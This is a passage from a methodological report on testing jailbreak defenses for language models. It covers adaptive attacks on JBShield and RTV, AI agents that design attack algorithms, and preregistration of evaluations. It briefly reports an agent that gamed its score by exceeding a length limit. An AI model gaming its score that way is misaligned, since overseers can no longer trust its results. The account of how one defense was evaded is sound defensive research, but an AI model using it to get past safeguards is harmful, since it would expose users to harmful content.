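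Following the steps doesn't guarantee a good test. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defense could satisfy every item on their checklist, and that some of the strongest known defenses don't satisfy all of them.

### Signs that an attack was too weak

An attack can fail because the defense works or because the attack is poorly designed. One way to tell is to vary the attacker's power. An attacker who knows more, has more resources or faces fewer restrictions can still do everything a weaker one can, so extra power should never lower the best achievable success rate. If the measured rate falls, the stronger attacker's search has missed inputs that work.

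*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists several such signs for image classifiers, and most of them carry over to jailbreaks.

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Success is still rising when the test ends | The budget was too small | More rounds or queries |
| Success never rises, however large the budget | The search is stuck, or the defense works | A different objective or kind of search |
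| A white-box attack does worse than a black-box one | The gradients mislead the search | An attack that doesn't use gradients |
| Random guessing finds successes that the search misses | The search is stuck or has a bug | A different kind of search |
| An adaptive attack does worse than an off-the-shelf one | The changes made the attack weaker | A new design, with both results reported |
| The attack fails even with no restrictions | A bug or a bad objective | Debugging before any further tests |

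If attack success stays flat as the budget grows, the attack may be a poor choice, or the budget may already be large enough. The second explanation is more convincing if success rose before leveling off and other kinds of attack level off at about the same rate. Comparing attacks helps because an adaptive attack can do worse than a standard one, as it did in the retest of Progent.

Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing attacks request by request, because averages can hide a flawed attack. A white-box attack might break 30 of 100 requests and a black-box attack 20, which looks right. But if the white-box attack missed ten of those 20, its search needs improvement.

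For an image classifier, an attack with no restrictions can replace the picture entirely, so it should always succeed. A rough equivalent for the invented filter is to raise its threshold until it blocks nothing. The adaptive attack should then do about as well as an ordinary attack does on the undefended model. If it doesn't, the attack's low success rate with the filter on is not evidence that the filter works.

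Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned signs like these into six automatic checks for attacks that use gradients. Two test whether the gradient exists and whether the model's output stays steady under tiny changes to the picture. Three detect a search that was still improving when it stopped, an attack that fools a simplified stand-in for the defense but not the defense itself, and an attack that fails even without restrictions. The sixth detects a bug they call "silent success", in which the program finds a working attack but returns a later attempt that fails. They found this bug in all four of the most-used attack libraries.

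They applied the checks to seven image defenses, mostly choosing ones that earlier work had shown were tested incorrectly. At least one check flagged each defense. One group of designers had attacked their model for only ten rounds, after which it still labeled 48% of the pictures correctly. After 100 rounds it labeled none correctly. For another defense, fixing the gradient calculation cut accuracy from 95% to 1%. No check flagged either of two tests that the researchers considered sound. These results are encouraging, but in most cases the researchers already knew whether the original test was flawed.

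When Pintor and colleagues ran two standard attacks on six newer models, their check for unrestricted attacks raised an alarm every time. The alarms mean that those attacks can't show whether the models are vulnerable. But a lack of alarms wouldn't prove that a defense is robust. Pintor and colleagues compare their checks to software tests, which can find known kinds of bug but can't show that a program has none.

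Some of these checks also suit gradient-free attacks on language models. A team can keep the best attempt from each run instead of the last one, plot the score after every round, and confirm that the attack ran against the whole system, not just the model behind the filter.

### Two adaptive attacks on JBShield

*JBShield* (2025) proposes a defense that measures how strongly a prompt activates two patterns in a model's internal states. The "toxic" pattern separates harmful requests from harmless ones, and the "jailbreak" pattern separates known jailbreaks from the same requests in plain form. The detector flags a prompt only if both measurements exceed their thresholds. A mitigation component strengthens the toxic pattern and weakens the jailbreak pattern to make the model more likely to refuse.

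The main result is almost the same as the invented filter's. Across nine attacks and five models, the average ASR fell from 61% to 2%. The designers tested more thoroughly than many others have. For five of the nine attacks, they generated new prompts against the defended model instead of reusing old ones. They also modified three attack methods to weaken the toxic pattern and strengthen the jailbreak pattern, then used each to generate 50 prompts per model. The modified version of GCG succeeded 0% of the time on Llama 3 8B, 14% on Mistral 7B and 4% on average.

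Derya and Sunar (2026) note in *Revisiting JBShield* that *JBShield* does not describe the modified objective in detail, and they found no public code for it. It is also unclear which component the designers attacked, because the text of *JBShield* describes attacks on the mitigation component, but the results table names the detector.

Derya and Sunar therefore built their own attacks on Llama 3 8B. Their attacker has full access to the model and the defense, and up to 600 rounds of search per request. Ordinary GCG did not get past JBShield. Their first design targeted only the model's tendency to refuse. The detector caught nearly everything this design produced, and the best version succeeded 6.1% of the time.

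Their second design targeted only the detector. It succeeded at most 14.2% of the time when it pushed down both measurements equally hard, but 50.0% of the time when it pushed down only the toxic measurement, because the detector flags a prompt only when both measurements are high. The final design combined this with the attack on refusal and succeeded 53.4% of the time against the detector and 30.7% against the mitigation component. When the researchers recalibrated JBShield with different numbers of example prompts, the success rate against the detector ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%.

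These percentages leave out requests for which the search found no candidate attack. The 53.4% is 47 successes out of 88 candidates, but the researchers started with 100 requests. Out of all 100 requests, the attack success rates are 47% against the detector and 27% against the mitigation component.

The correction also affects Derya and Sunar's conclusion that an attack on JBShield has to target both refusal and the detector. The simpler attack, which lowered only the toxic measurement, succeeded with 47 of its 94 candidates, so it too broke 47 of 100 requests. By this count, targeting refusal as well did not help against the detector.

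Even so, the retest did not reproduce the original 0%. Luck can't explain the difference, because an attack with a true success rate of 47% would essentially never fail 50 times in a row. A huge budget doesn't explain it either, since the final attack took about 40 rounds on average when it found a candidate. The choice of requests seems to matter little, because the attack succeeded on 46 of 100 requests from JBShield's own test set. However, the retest covered only one of the five original models, a model on which the designers had reported 0%.

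Both teams adapted GCG to JBShield and tried to weaken the toxic pattern, but one measured 0% and the other 47%. The designers' attack may have had goals that interfered with each other, as happened in Derya and Sunar's second design, or it may have stopped too early. Readers can't tell which without knowing the attack's objective and number of rounds. They therefore learn very little about how hard a test was from the word "adaptive" alone.

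### The 7% for JBShield's successor

Derya and Sunar then proposed their own defense, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV). It measures how closely the model's internal states match the pattern linked to refusal at three layers and five positions in the prompt, which gives 15 readings. It flags a prompt if the readings look unlike those of both ordinary harmless and ordinary harmful prompts. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts by mistake, RTV caught all 164 prompts they tested from the attack on JBShield.

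That was a static test, because the attack had targeted a different defense. They then designed two attacks against RTV, again with full access, and the better one succeeded on 7% of requests. There are several signs that this attack may have been too weak.

- The search used an average of 514.5 of its 600 rounds, so most searches ran to the limit or close to it. Derya and Sunar point out that the successful searches took only 181 rounds on average, which suggests that more rounds would add little. That is a reasonable argument, but it rests on seven successes, and they could have tested it by raising the limit.
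- The attack balances two goals, suppressing refusal and avoiding detection. The researchers tried five weights for the second goal on 20 requests, and the smallest worked best. When the best setting is at the end of the range, one outside the range may be better.
- RTV flagged only 58% of prompts from PAIR, an ordinary black-box attack that nobody had adapted to it.

The PAIR result is the most worrying. *JBShield* reports a 30% success rate for PAIR against undefended Llama 3 8B. If RTV misses successful and unsuccessful PAIR prompts equally often, PAIR would succeed against it on about 13% of requests (42% of 30%), nearly twice the rate of the white-box attack. The figure could be lower, because RTV lets through prompts that look like plain harmful requests, which the model will usually refuse anyway. To find out, someone would have to run PAIR against the whole system and judge the replies.

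Derya and Sunar acknowledge that the result on PAIR is weak and that they tested only one model. They also leave for later work attacks that change the numbers representing the input instead of its text. Other researchers have used such attacks to beat related detectors.

None of this shows that RTV is weak or that its designers held back in attacking it. But they had a reason to want a high attack success rate against JBShield and a low one against RTV. When their first attack on JBShield did poorly, they worked out why and designed a second, then a third. Poor results from their attacks on RTV, however, helped their paper. JBShield's designers also had a reason to want a low rate when they measured 0% against their own defense.

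Anyone who attacks their own defense has this conflict of interest, because they decide when to stop trying. Carlini and colleagues ask designers to change their mindset completely and try as hard as possible to show that the defense fails. They quote Richard Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool". Good intentions may not be enough, so it is safer if someone who benefits from a successful attack runs it. A team that can't arrange this could at least redesign its attacks as many times for its own defense as for a rival's, and report both numbers.

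### Attacks designed by AI agents

Automating the attacker is another way to reduce the designers' influence. *Claudini*, released in March 2026 and later revised, describes AI agents that design attack algorithms. An agent writes programs that search for jailbreaks, rather than writing the jailbreaks itself. It starts with a library of more than 30 published white-box attacks and their results, writes a new search program, runs it with a fixed amount of compute, checks the score and tries again.

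The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The test used 40 requests that the agents had not seen, all about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best published attack got 47.5% of them past the classifier, while the best attacks from two separate agent runs got 75% and 80% through. An attack counted as successful if the classifier passed the request, whether or not another model would have answered it.

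The second target was MetaSecAlign, one of the 12 defenses in the retest by Nasr and colleagues. The best agent-designed attacks made its 70B version print a chosen word in all 50 test cases. The best published method, after automated tuning, had a success rate of 82%. The agents had developed their attacks on unrelated models and a different task.

The 80% is somewhat inflated because the researchers reported whichever version from each run of 100 did best on the 40 test requests. With so few requests, luck could explain part of the 32-point gain, but probably not most of it.

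*Claudini* argues that any new defense should at least have to withstand automated search of this kind. This is a good argument for rejecting defenses that fail, because an agent-designed attack that succeeds within a defense's threat model shows that the defense is broken, and the test takes little of an expert's time.

But "survived automated search" is nearly as vague as "adaptive", because the designers still choose the agent, the library and the budget, and these choices affect the result. On a task where lower scores are better, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.12 with the full library and 2.12 when it started with only GCG. GLM-5.1, another of the four agents, did worse than the best published method after tuning.

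Someone also has to supervise the agents. In one run, after about 95 versions, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to game the score, for example by exceeding the length limit. This raised its score on the training request without improving its results on new requests. The attacks also need white-box access, so only a closed model's developers can run them on it.

The biggest limitation is that people set the objective and the agents only improved the search. For the safeguard model, the researchers had already chosen the output that would make it pass a request, and the agents looked for better ways to force that output. This helped raise success within a budget, but the agents did not have to find out what the defense relied on. With JBShield, for example, a better search for the usual opening words might never have revealed that lowering one of the two measurements was enough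 to evade the defense.

*AutoAdvExBench*, the 2025 benchmark of image defenses, comes closer to testing that skill, because each agent has to break a particular defense by itself. According to *Claudini*, the best agents broke 21% of the real defenses and 75% of those set up like hacking-contest exercises, so success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on real defenses. Agents have improved a lot since then, so the 21% is probably out of date. The newer results in *Claudini* show what agents can do with a fixed objective, but they don't update that score.

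In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and always need tuning to the particular defense. Agents can now do much of that tuning. A better minimum would also have a person or an agent read the defense's code, look for a weak point and change the attack's objective to target it. If those attempts fail, they are stronger evidence that the defense works than a failed search with a standard objective.

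### Claiming a cost of attack

A designer might object that an attacker with unlimited resources will beat any defense, so a thorough enough test can end only one way. The answer is to report the ASR at several budgets and claim only that attacks within a stated budget will mostly fail. The team with the invented filter might publish these figures, also invented, for an attacker who knows how the filter works:

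| Queries per request | Requests broken without the filter | Requests broken with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 2% |
| 10 | 81% | 5% |
| 100 | 93% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 37% |

The team could then claim that an attacker who uses these methods and sends at most 100 queries per request will break about 14% of the requests. Readers who expect a more persistent attacker can look at the last row. The column without the filter shows how much protection the filter adds. Here an attacker needs more than 1,000 queries per request to break 60% of the requests with the filter, but only one without it.

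Everyone has to count the query budget the same way. Luo and Han set one query limit for each group of similar attacks and count a request as broken if any attempt within that limit succeeds. Variants of an attack share the limit, so an attack with more variants gets no extra queries.

The results for RTV depend heavily on how rounds are counted. Derya and Sunar report that the attack on RTV took an average of 514.5 rounds, 13 times the average of 39.6 for the attack on JBShield. But the 39.6 seems to leave out failed searches. Twelve of the 100 requests produced no candidate against JBShield, and by the researchers' own rules those searches should have run for all 600 rounds, which alone would bring the average to at least 72. With the failures included, the average is about 107, and the attack on RTV took about five times as many rounds.

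A more useful measure is the total number of rounds divided by the number of requests broken. On the same assumption, this is about 230 for JBShield and 7,350 for RTV, 32 times as many. RTV looks better by this measure than by the one its designers used, unless a stronger attack would break the requests in fewer rounds.

Nasr and colleagues would give little weight to a difference of this size, because they don't count a few days of computing as a real barrier. They accept that a defense can rely on the attacker's limited computing power, as cryptography does, but breaking a good cipher takes more computation than current technology can provide.

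A resource limit is more likely to stop an attacker if the defender controls the resource. Someone with a copy of the model can rent more processors, and a few days of computing is worth paying for if the answer is valuable enough. Someone who has to use a company's service also needs to send queries, which the company can count and cut off. For that attacker, a claim that a defense withstands 100 queries could be meaningful, as long as the company stops people before they send many more and they can't easily open new accounts.

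The effort needed for an attack can also fall quickly. In *Claudini*, agent-designed attacks raised the success rate against the safeguard model from 47.5% to 80% with the same computing budget as the published attacks. The effort measured in a test is therefore the most an attacker would need to get the same result, and a better attack may need much less. A claim about the effort required should give the date and name the attacks tested.

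## Registering the evaluation before it is run

A team that attacks its own defense decides when to stop and, once the results are in, which of them go in the abstract. In the invented figures for different query budgets, attackers broke 5% of the requests with 10 queries each and 37% with 1,000, so the filter team could choose its headline figure from a wide range. Preregistration removes that choice by making the team commit to when it will stop and which results it will report before anyone knows them.

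### What registration fixes in a clinical trial

A clinical trial registration names the primary outcome, the one measure by which the researchers will judge the treatment. A full plan also specifies the comparison, the number of patients, the stopping rule and the analysis. Each item rules out one way of making a result look better after the fact, and each has a counterpart in tests of a jailbreak defense.

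| What the plan fixes | What it prevents in a trial | The same abuse with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Measuring many things and headlining the one that came out well | Headlining whichever judge or query limit gives the lowest figure |
| Comparison | Switching to a control group that makes the drug look better | Measuring the 60% with stronger attacks than the 2% |
| Sample size | Adding or dropping patients after a look at the data | Reporting only a subset of requests on which the filter did well |
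| Stopping rule | Collecting data until the result looks right, then stopping | Ending the attack while few requests have broken |
| Analysis | Trying several tests or exclusion rules and keeping the best | Deciding afterwards that borderline replies were harmless |

Stopping a jailbreak evaluation early always favors the defense, because the number of requests broken out of a fixed set can only go up as people keep attacking. The stopping rule works differently in a drug trial, where the measured effect can rise or fall as more patients join.

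### Evidence that registration changes results

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded mainly by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later (8%). All of the later teams, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their trials before publication.

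Registration may have caused the drop by preventing researchers from choosing their primary outcome afterwards. Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the primary outcome. If researchers could have made that measure the primary outcome afterwards, as many as 14 of the 25 (56%) might have reported success, almost the same share as before 2000. The papers for seven of the 30 earlier trials did not specify a primary outcome.

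But other things changed around 2000 along with registration, and Kaplan and Irvin state that their design does not allow causal conclusions. They could rule out some explanations, such as a change in placebo use, because about the same share of trials used a placebo in both periods. They could not rule out that ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for new treatments to add, or that the NHLBI's closer involvement in the later trials affected the results.

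A change in what the trials measured probably doesn't explain the drop in successes. Earlier trials more often used intermediate measures such as blood pressure or artery width. But among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, about seven of 14 succeeded before 2000 and one of 21 afterwards, going by the outcomes Kaplan and Irvin list. Null results are common in very large trials anyway. Of the 120 covered in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 significantly favored the treatment on the primary outcome.

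In psychology, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. Of the ordinary papers, 96% reported support for their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports. They think a plausible reason for the gap is that registered reports have less publication bias and fewer false positives. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*, give two other possible reasons. Authors who know that a journal will publish either result may test riskier hypotheses, and the format may attract people who already report their work carefully.

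Registration without a promise of publication may do much less. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) matched 193 ordinary preregistered studies with 193 similar unregistered ones and found that the average share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The preregistered studies had larger samples, with a median of 216 against 116. Scheel and colleagues counted results differently, so their 44% is not strictly comparable with the 69%, but the two studies together suggest that a time-stamped plan matters less than a journal's commitment to publish whatever the result.

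Registration mainly restrains selective reporting, but most of the large gaps between published and retested figures for jailbreak defenses seem to come from weak attacks. A team that registers five old attacks and runs exactly those five has followed its plan but learned very little about its defense. A useful plan therefore has to specify how hard the attackers will try.

### Proposals for machine learning

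In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) searched the main archive of papers on natural language processing (NLP) and found four that mentioned preregistration. They drew up questions for researchers to answer before an experiment, such as what they expect to find, how they will measure it, and which data and settings they will use. For hypotheses that emerge only from looking at data, they suggest registering a follow-up study, for example on a new test set.

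Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, replied with a dialogue between two invented philosophers. Zeny, who favors registration, expects it to bring early feedback on methods and reduce cherry-picking. Socart suspects that researchers will explore first and register only what worked. He also worries that if registration becomes a badge of honor, supervisors will encourage students to test hypotheses they already have instead of exploring. He thinks people who have publicly predicted success will be slower to admit failure.

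By Socart's reasoning, a paper claiming that a jailbreak defense works should meet a higher bar than one claiming that it doesn't. Socart sets the higher bar for negative results, but that is because a researcher can show that a technique helps by finding one setting in which it does, and would have to try every setting to show that it doesn't. With a jailbreak defense, the positive claim is the one that covers every case.

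Søgaard and colleagues propose a compromise in which reviewers could reject a paper for lack of registration only if it tests a hypothesis and a false positive would be harmful, as with software that supports medical or legal decisions. They think errors in most NLP research are tolerable because other researchers correct them quickly. A claim that a defense works seems to meet both conditions, and a false one could be harmful because a company that believes it may release a model it would otherwise hold back. Researchers also don't always correct such errors quickly, because they mostly retest well-known defenses.

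*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) proposes a two-part form that comes closer to fitting a defense than other proposals do. Researchers complete the first part before they train a model, stating the question, the data, the measure of success and the methods they will compare it with. They complete the second part when the model is final but before they test it. In this part they describe the model, say whether they have already seen the test data and list any changes to the first part. Developers can experiment freely between the two parts.

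Hofman and colleagues tried the form on six PhD students, who used it while building a model to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers. Each 90-minute session included an introduction and a closing interview. Several students needed reminders to commit to one approach. When asked in the interview what they would do if the test score was lower than they expected, three described steps that would have reused the test data, which could inflate the final score. Six students are too few to show that the form improves research, but their answers show that people can fill in a plan without understanding why they should keep to it.

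*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) provides a template for studies that treat language models as the subjects of psychological experiments. Researchers use it to record the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings, the rules for retries and refusals, the judge's prompt, and how many prompts and models they tried during development. Trying 15 prompts before choosing one is not necessarily wrong, but readers should know about the other 14.

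To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested whether models exhibit anchoring, the human tendency to let an irrelevant number pull an estimate toward it. She crossed nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers, which gave 2,430 versions of one experiment. On a scale where zero means no anchoring and people typically score 0.3 to 0.6, the results ranged from below zero to above 1. A researcher could pick three models that all showed the effect and present them as evidence that it generalizes.

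The demonstration shows the range of results that researchers could have reported, but not how often they take advantage of it. Some of the spread also reflects real differences between models. A defense team has similar freedom in choosing its attacks, judges and settings. The earlier examples showed this, with attack success rates (ASRs) from 16% to 100% for the same attack and model.

Preregistration has not become routine. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that AI venues do not require it and a few conference workshops on it drew little work compared with the main conferences. They want venues to make preregistration mandatory.

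### How to register an attack that does not exist yet

Attackers develop an adaptive attack in response to the defense, so nobody can write it down in advance. Registering only the planned methods doesn't help much either, because attackers often discard their first ideas once they learn what the defense relies on.

The plan can fix the conditions of the search for attacks without specifying the attacks themselves. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* similarly suggests registering the method for choosing model settings when researchers cannot predict the settings. Vaccaro's template allows a study to proceed in stages if the researchers write down the rule for each decision beforehand. A defense plan might allow the attackers another week if they are still finding new successes on the last day of practice.

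The defense has to stay fixed, or the team could patch each hole as the attackers find it and report only the final result. To prove that it changed nothing, the team can publish a hash of its files. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file gives a different string. Anyone who later gets the files can recalculate the hash and compare. The team can't do this for a model on another company's servers, so it should instead record the version and dates and keep every input and output, as Vaccaro recommends.

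The plan should also say who will attack the defense and what they gain if they succeed, because designers attacking their own work have a reason to stop too soon. It should set the attack success rate that counts as failure. Without that threshold, the filter team could call 2% or 8% a success and 15% "a substantial reduction". The team must also promise to report every attack anyone runs, including those in practice sessions, because the plan cannot list them in advance for readers to check.

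### A specimen registration

Suppose the filter team wants to replace its 2% result on 100 requests with a claim people can rely on. Its registration might look like this invented example.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | Attackers with 100 queries per request will break fewer than 10% of requests of the kind tested |
| Frozen defense | Filter version 1.0, its threshold, and a fixed downloadable model behind it; the registry holds a hash of all the files |
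| Threat model | The attackers want usable answers to harmful requests. They have the filter's code but see only final replies during the attack |
| Attackers | Three experienced outsiders; an independent organizer selects them |
| Incentives | A fixed fee, plus $50 for each request they break |
| Practice | Ten working days and 20,000 queries on 50 practice requests. If they break a new one on day nine or ten, they get five more days and 10,000 more queries |
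| Test requests | 300 new ones, which the organizer draws at random from a larger pool after receiving the hash |
| Test budget | 100 queries per request, counting all attacks together |
| Judge | Attackers submit up to three replies per request. Two people compare each reply with the original request, using a written standard, and a third settles disagreements |
| Primary outcome | The number of the 300 requests for which the judges rule at least one reply harmful |
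| Failure threshold | The claim fails if attackers break 20 or more |
| Check on the attack | The attackers repeat the test with the filter off. If they break fewer than 180 requests, a low count with the filter on supports no claim |
| Harmless requests | 2,000, at the same filter threshold. The claim also fails if the filter refuses more than 20 |
| Stopping rule | Work on a request ends after 100 queries or three submissions. The test ends when attackers have finished all 300 |
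| Changes | If the team alters the filter, it reports the results so far and registers the new version separately |
| Reporting | Within 90 days, whatever the result: every attack tried, in practice or in the test, with its queries and outcome |

The failure threshold depends on the number of requests in the test. If attackers' true success rate were 10%, they would succeed on 19 or fewer of 300 requests less than 2.5% of the time, so a count that low is good evidence that the rate is under 10%. The test also has to be large enough that a good filter will usually pass. A filter with a true rate of 5% would pass about 88% of the time with 300 requests. With only 100 requests, the limit would have to be four, and the same filter would pass just 44% of the time.

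The check with the filter off guards against a weak attack. Its threshold, 180 of 300 requests, matches the 60% that ordinary attacks had already broken on the undefended model. If attackers fall short of that, their failure to get past the filter is little evidence that it works. Attackers who pass the check may still miss the best way past the filter, so the plan also pays them to look for it.

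Suppose the results match the earlier invented figures, with 14% of requests broken at 100 queries. That is 42 of the 300, so the claim fails. At 10 queries the figure is 5%, or 15 requests, which is under the limit. A team that hadn't registered its plan could put the 10-query figure in its abstract and the rest in an appendix. A team that had registered its plan can still report the 10-query figure, but anyone who reads the plan will see that the test was set at 100 queries.

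### Which findings count as confirmatory

A confirmatory finding answers a question written into the plan in advance, using the method specified there. The specimen has three: the count of broken requests, the check with the filter off, and the count of harmless requests refused. Everything else is exploratory, including the success rate at 10 queries, the kinds of request that broke most often, the attack that worked best, and any explanation of why it worked.

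Exploratory findings can suggest what to test next, but in medicine they are weak evidence alone. If researchers compare a drug's effect in 20 groups of patients, one group may well show a benefit by chance. Favorable exploratory findings about a jailbreak filter are weak evidence for the same reason. If attackers tried 15 kinds of attack and none that used translation succeeded, the team may suspect that its filter stops translation attacks. Before claiming that, it should register and run a new test with attackers skilled at them.

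Evidence that the filter fails doesn't need to be registered in advance. Suppose that a week after the test, one of the attackers thinks of a new method and gets past the filter on 200 of the 300 requests, using at most 100 queries for each. Nobody registered the method, but other people can rerun it on the frozen filter and judge the replies. If it works again on new requests, the claim is false. A working attack that stays within the threat model should therefore never be ignored because it is labeled "exploratory".

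### Objections and replies

Vaccaro argues that the low cost of experiments on language models makes registering them more necessary, because researchers can easily try many versions until one works. She is responding to Horton and colleagues, who wrote of registration that "it is hard to see what the benefit would be" when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. She compares these experiments with reviews of published studies, which also cost little to redo and which researchers now widely register.

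Jailbreak evaluations are easy to run, which strengthens the case for registration but also makes it easy to cheat. A team can run everything first, find out what works and then register it. Vaccaro's template asks researchers to disclose their pilot tests and confirm that they have not begun collecting data. Both requirements depend on honesty, although making a false statement on record is riskier than staying silent. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that nobody can stop a determined fraudster from registering a finished study or filing several plans.

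The specimen depends less on trust because, although the team can practice beforehand, it cannot do so on requests the organizer has not yet drawn or against attackers who have not yet started. The team could run several such tests and publish only the best result, but each test would cost money and leave an entry in the registry.

A second worry is that designing a defense is exploratory work. Van Miltenburg and colleagues quote the statisticians Gelman and Loken, who say they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses ahead of time. This is a strong argument against making designers register every idea, but the specimen registration begins only after the design is finished. A team that doesn't want to register an evaluation can still publish an exploratory paper, reporting, for example, that a new kind of filter stopped five known attacks in the team's own tests and that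 nobody has yet tried to break it.

Socart's concern about prestige is harder to answer. If reviewers come to see registered work as better, they may undervalue odd ideas from people who can't afford outside attackers. The specimen would cost up to $30,000 in bonuses alone if attackers broke every request both with and without the filter. Søgaard and colleagues' rule helps because it would require registration only for high-stakes confirmatory claims.

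Preregistration also takes time, which matters in a field that moves quickly. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams cite a survey in which researchers said preregistration could cause stress and lengthen projects but still recommended it overall. Van Miltenburg and colleagues say that in their experience it adds little work. In the study by van den Akker and colleagues, journals took about as long to review preregistered papers as others, 258 days on average against 269. For a jailbreak defense, most of the delay would come from work on the attack, and a team that wants to claim its defense works should spend that time anyway.

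Finally, a public plan might help attackers by revealing which defense a company is about to use, what its makers fear and which harmful requests they consider most dangerous. Kerckhoffs' principle addresses part of this concern, because a defense that fails once people know how it works was never strong. But it doesn't justify publishing a list of 300 dangerous requests. Early publication could also spoil the test by letting the developers tune the filter to the requests before they freeze it.

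### Sealed plans and registered reports

A sealed plan avoids most of these risks. Some registries let researchers file a time-stamped plan and keep it private until the work is finished. A company that doesn't want to give its plan to a registry could publish only a hash of it, then release the plan later so readers can check that the two match. The company can withhold the most dangerous requests from the public version and let an independent reviewer confirm that the attackers used them.

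Sealing plans could bring back selective reporting, because a company could file ten with different thresholds and open only the one its filter passed. To prevent this, a registry could show how many plans each team has sealed for a given defense and open all of them on a fixed date. Sealing would also hide from other researchers that a test was under way, so two groups might do the same work. Readers would learn more from two independent attacks on a filter than from one, though Søgaard and colleagues count the duplication as a drawback.

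Registered reports go further, because reviewers can ask for changes to the plan before the test is run. Chambers and Tzavella explain that the journal's promise to publish holds only if the researchers follow the accepted plan and draw conclusions that fit the evidence. Reviewers check both in a second stage, after the test. When Chambers and Tzavella wrote, 295 journals offered the format, mainly in the life and social sciences.

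For defenses, the first stage is the most valuable part. A reviewer who sees that the filter team plans to use five old attacks can ask for better ones while there is still time to run them. Ordinary registration gives nobody that chance. The promise to publish would also encourage designers to write up defenses that fail, which they now have little reason to do.

At the second stage, the format bars reviewers from reopening the methods and editors from rejecting a paper because of new concerns about them. This rule protects authors from reviewers who dislike the results, but it suits defenses badly. If someone publishes a much stronger attack between the two stages, the journal could publish a favorable result from a test that its reviewers know is out of date. To deal with this, the plan could require the attackers to consider every relevant attack that is public on the day the test begins,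 and require the paper to state that date beside its main result.

In a variant called results-blind review, researchers finish the study first but show reviewers only the methods until the journal has decided whether to accept the paper. This causes less delay, and it keeps reviewers from favoring positive results. But the reviewers see the plan too late to improve it, and the researchers already know what they found. A team testing a filter could still run eight attacks, describe only five and submit a methods section that looks complete.

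## A reporting checklist for defense papers

Unless authors have to account for every attack they tried, reviewers can't tell when a methods section leaves out three of eight. Medical journals had a similar problem with reports of clinical trials, and many now ask authors to follow a checklist called CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), first published in 1996. Much of it would suit papers on jailbreak defenses, but it has no item on how hard anyone tried to make the treatment fail, so a checklist for defenses also needs items of its own.

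### What CONSORT asks for

The current version, *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items and a diagram that tracks patients through the trial. The researchers surveyed 317 people, mostly statisticians and other specialists in research methods, and then settled the wording with 30 invited experts. The new items include data sharing, the authors' conflicts of interest, how the researchers looked for harms, and how they actually gave the treatment. The statistician Doug Altman described the aim in 1996, when he wrote that readers "should not have to infer what was probably done".

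The CONSORT-AI extension covers trials of medical treatments that involve AI, such as software that flags suspicious tissue during a colonoscopy. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) added 14 items to the 2010 version of CONSORT. Authors have to state which version of the algorithm they used, how they handled poor-quality input, what errors the system made and whether others can access the code. All of this would be useful in a defense paper, but none of the 14 items covers deliberate attempts to defeat the system.

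### A complete report of a weak test

Hopewell and colleagues warn that CONSORT is "not meant to be used as a quality assessment instrument". A trial report satisfies the item on blinding even if it states that everyone knew which patients got the drug. In *Rigor in AI*, Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) similarly separate the question of whether AI researchers describe their methods clearly from the question of whether those methods are appropriate.

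The team with the invented filter could report that the filter's designers ran five published attacks, unmodified, once per request. The test would be weak but well reported. Another team might hire skilled attackers for a month and write only that "extensive testing found few failures", which leaves readers unable to tell whether the test was strong. The first paper is more useful because its readers can see how little the 2% means.

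A checklist mainly fixes the second team's problem. It may also help with the first team's, since a team that has to write "none" next to "attacks adapted to this defense" might decide to run one, but it can't force the team to.

### Items that carry over

A companion paper, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), gives the clinical reason for each item. The example wording below is invented.

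CONSORT's flow diagram shows how many patients the researchers assigned to each treatment, and how many of those received it, dropped out and were included in the final count. Patients who drop out are often unlike those who stay, for instance because the treatment made them ill, so leaving them out can bias the result. The filter team's result could be biased in a similar way. Suppose the team ran the attack on 120 requests, the attack program crashed on 20, and the team counted only the other 100. With the two known successes, the true success rate could be anywhere from 1.7% (2 of 120) to 18% (22 of 120). The team should write, "We selected 150 requests, removed 30 duplicates and ran the attack on the remaining 120. The attack program crashed on 20, and we judged replies to the other 100."

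A paper should account for its attacks in the same way. Leaving out a request changes the final count by at most one, but an omitted attack might have succeeded on all 100 requests. The paper could say, "We tried eight attacks during development and testing. The appendix gives the budget and result for each, including three that we left out of the final test."

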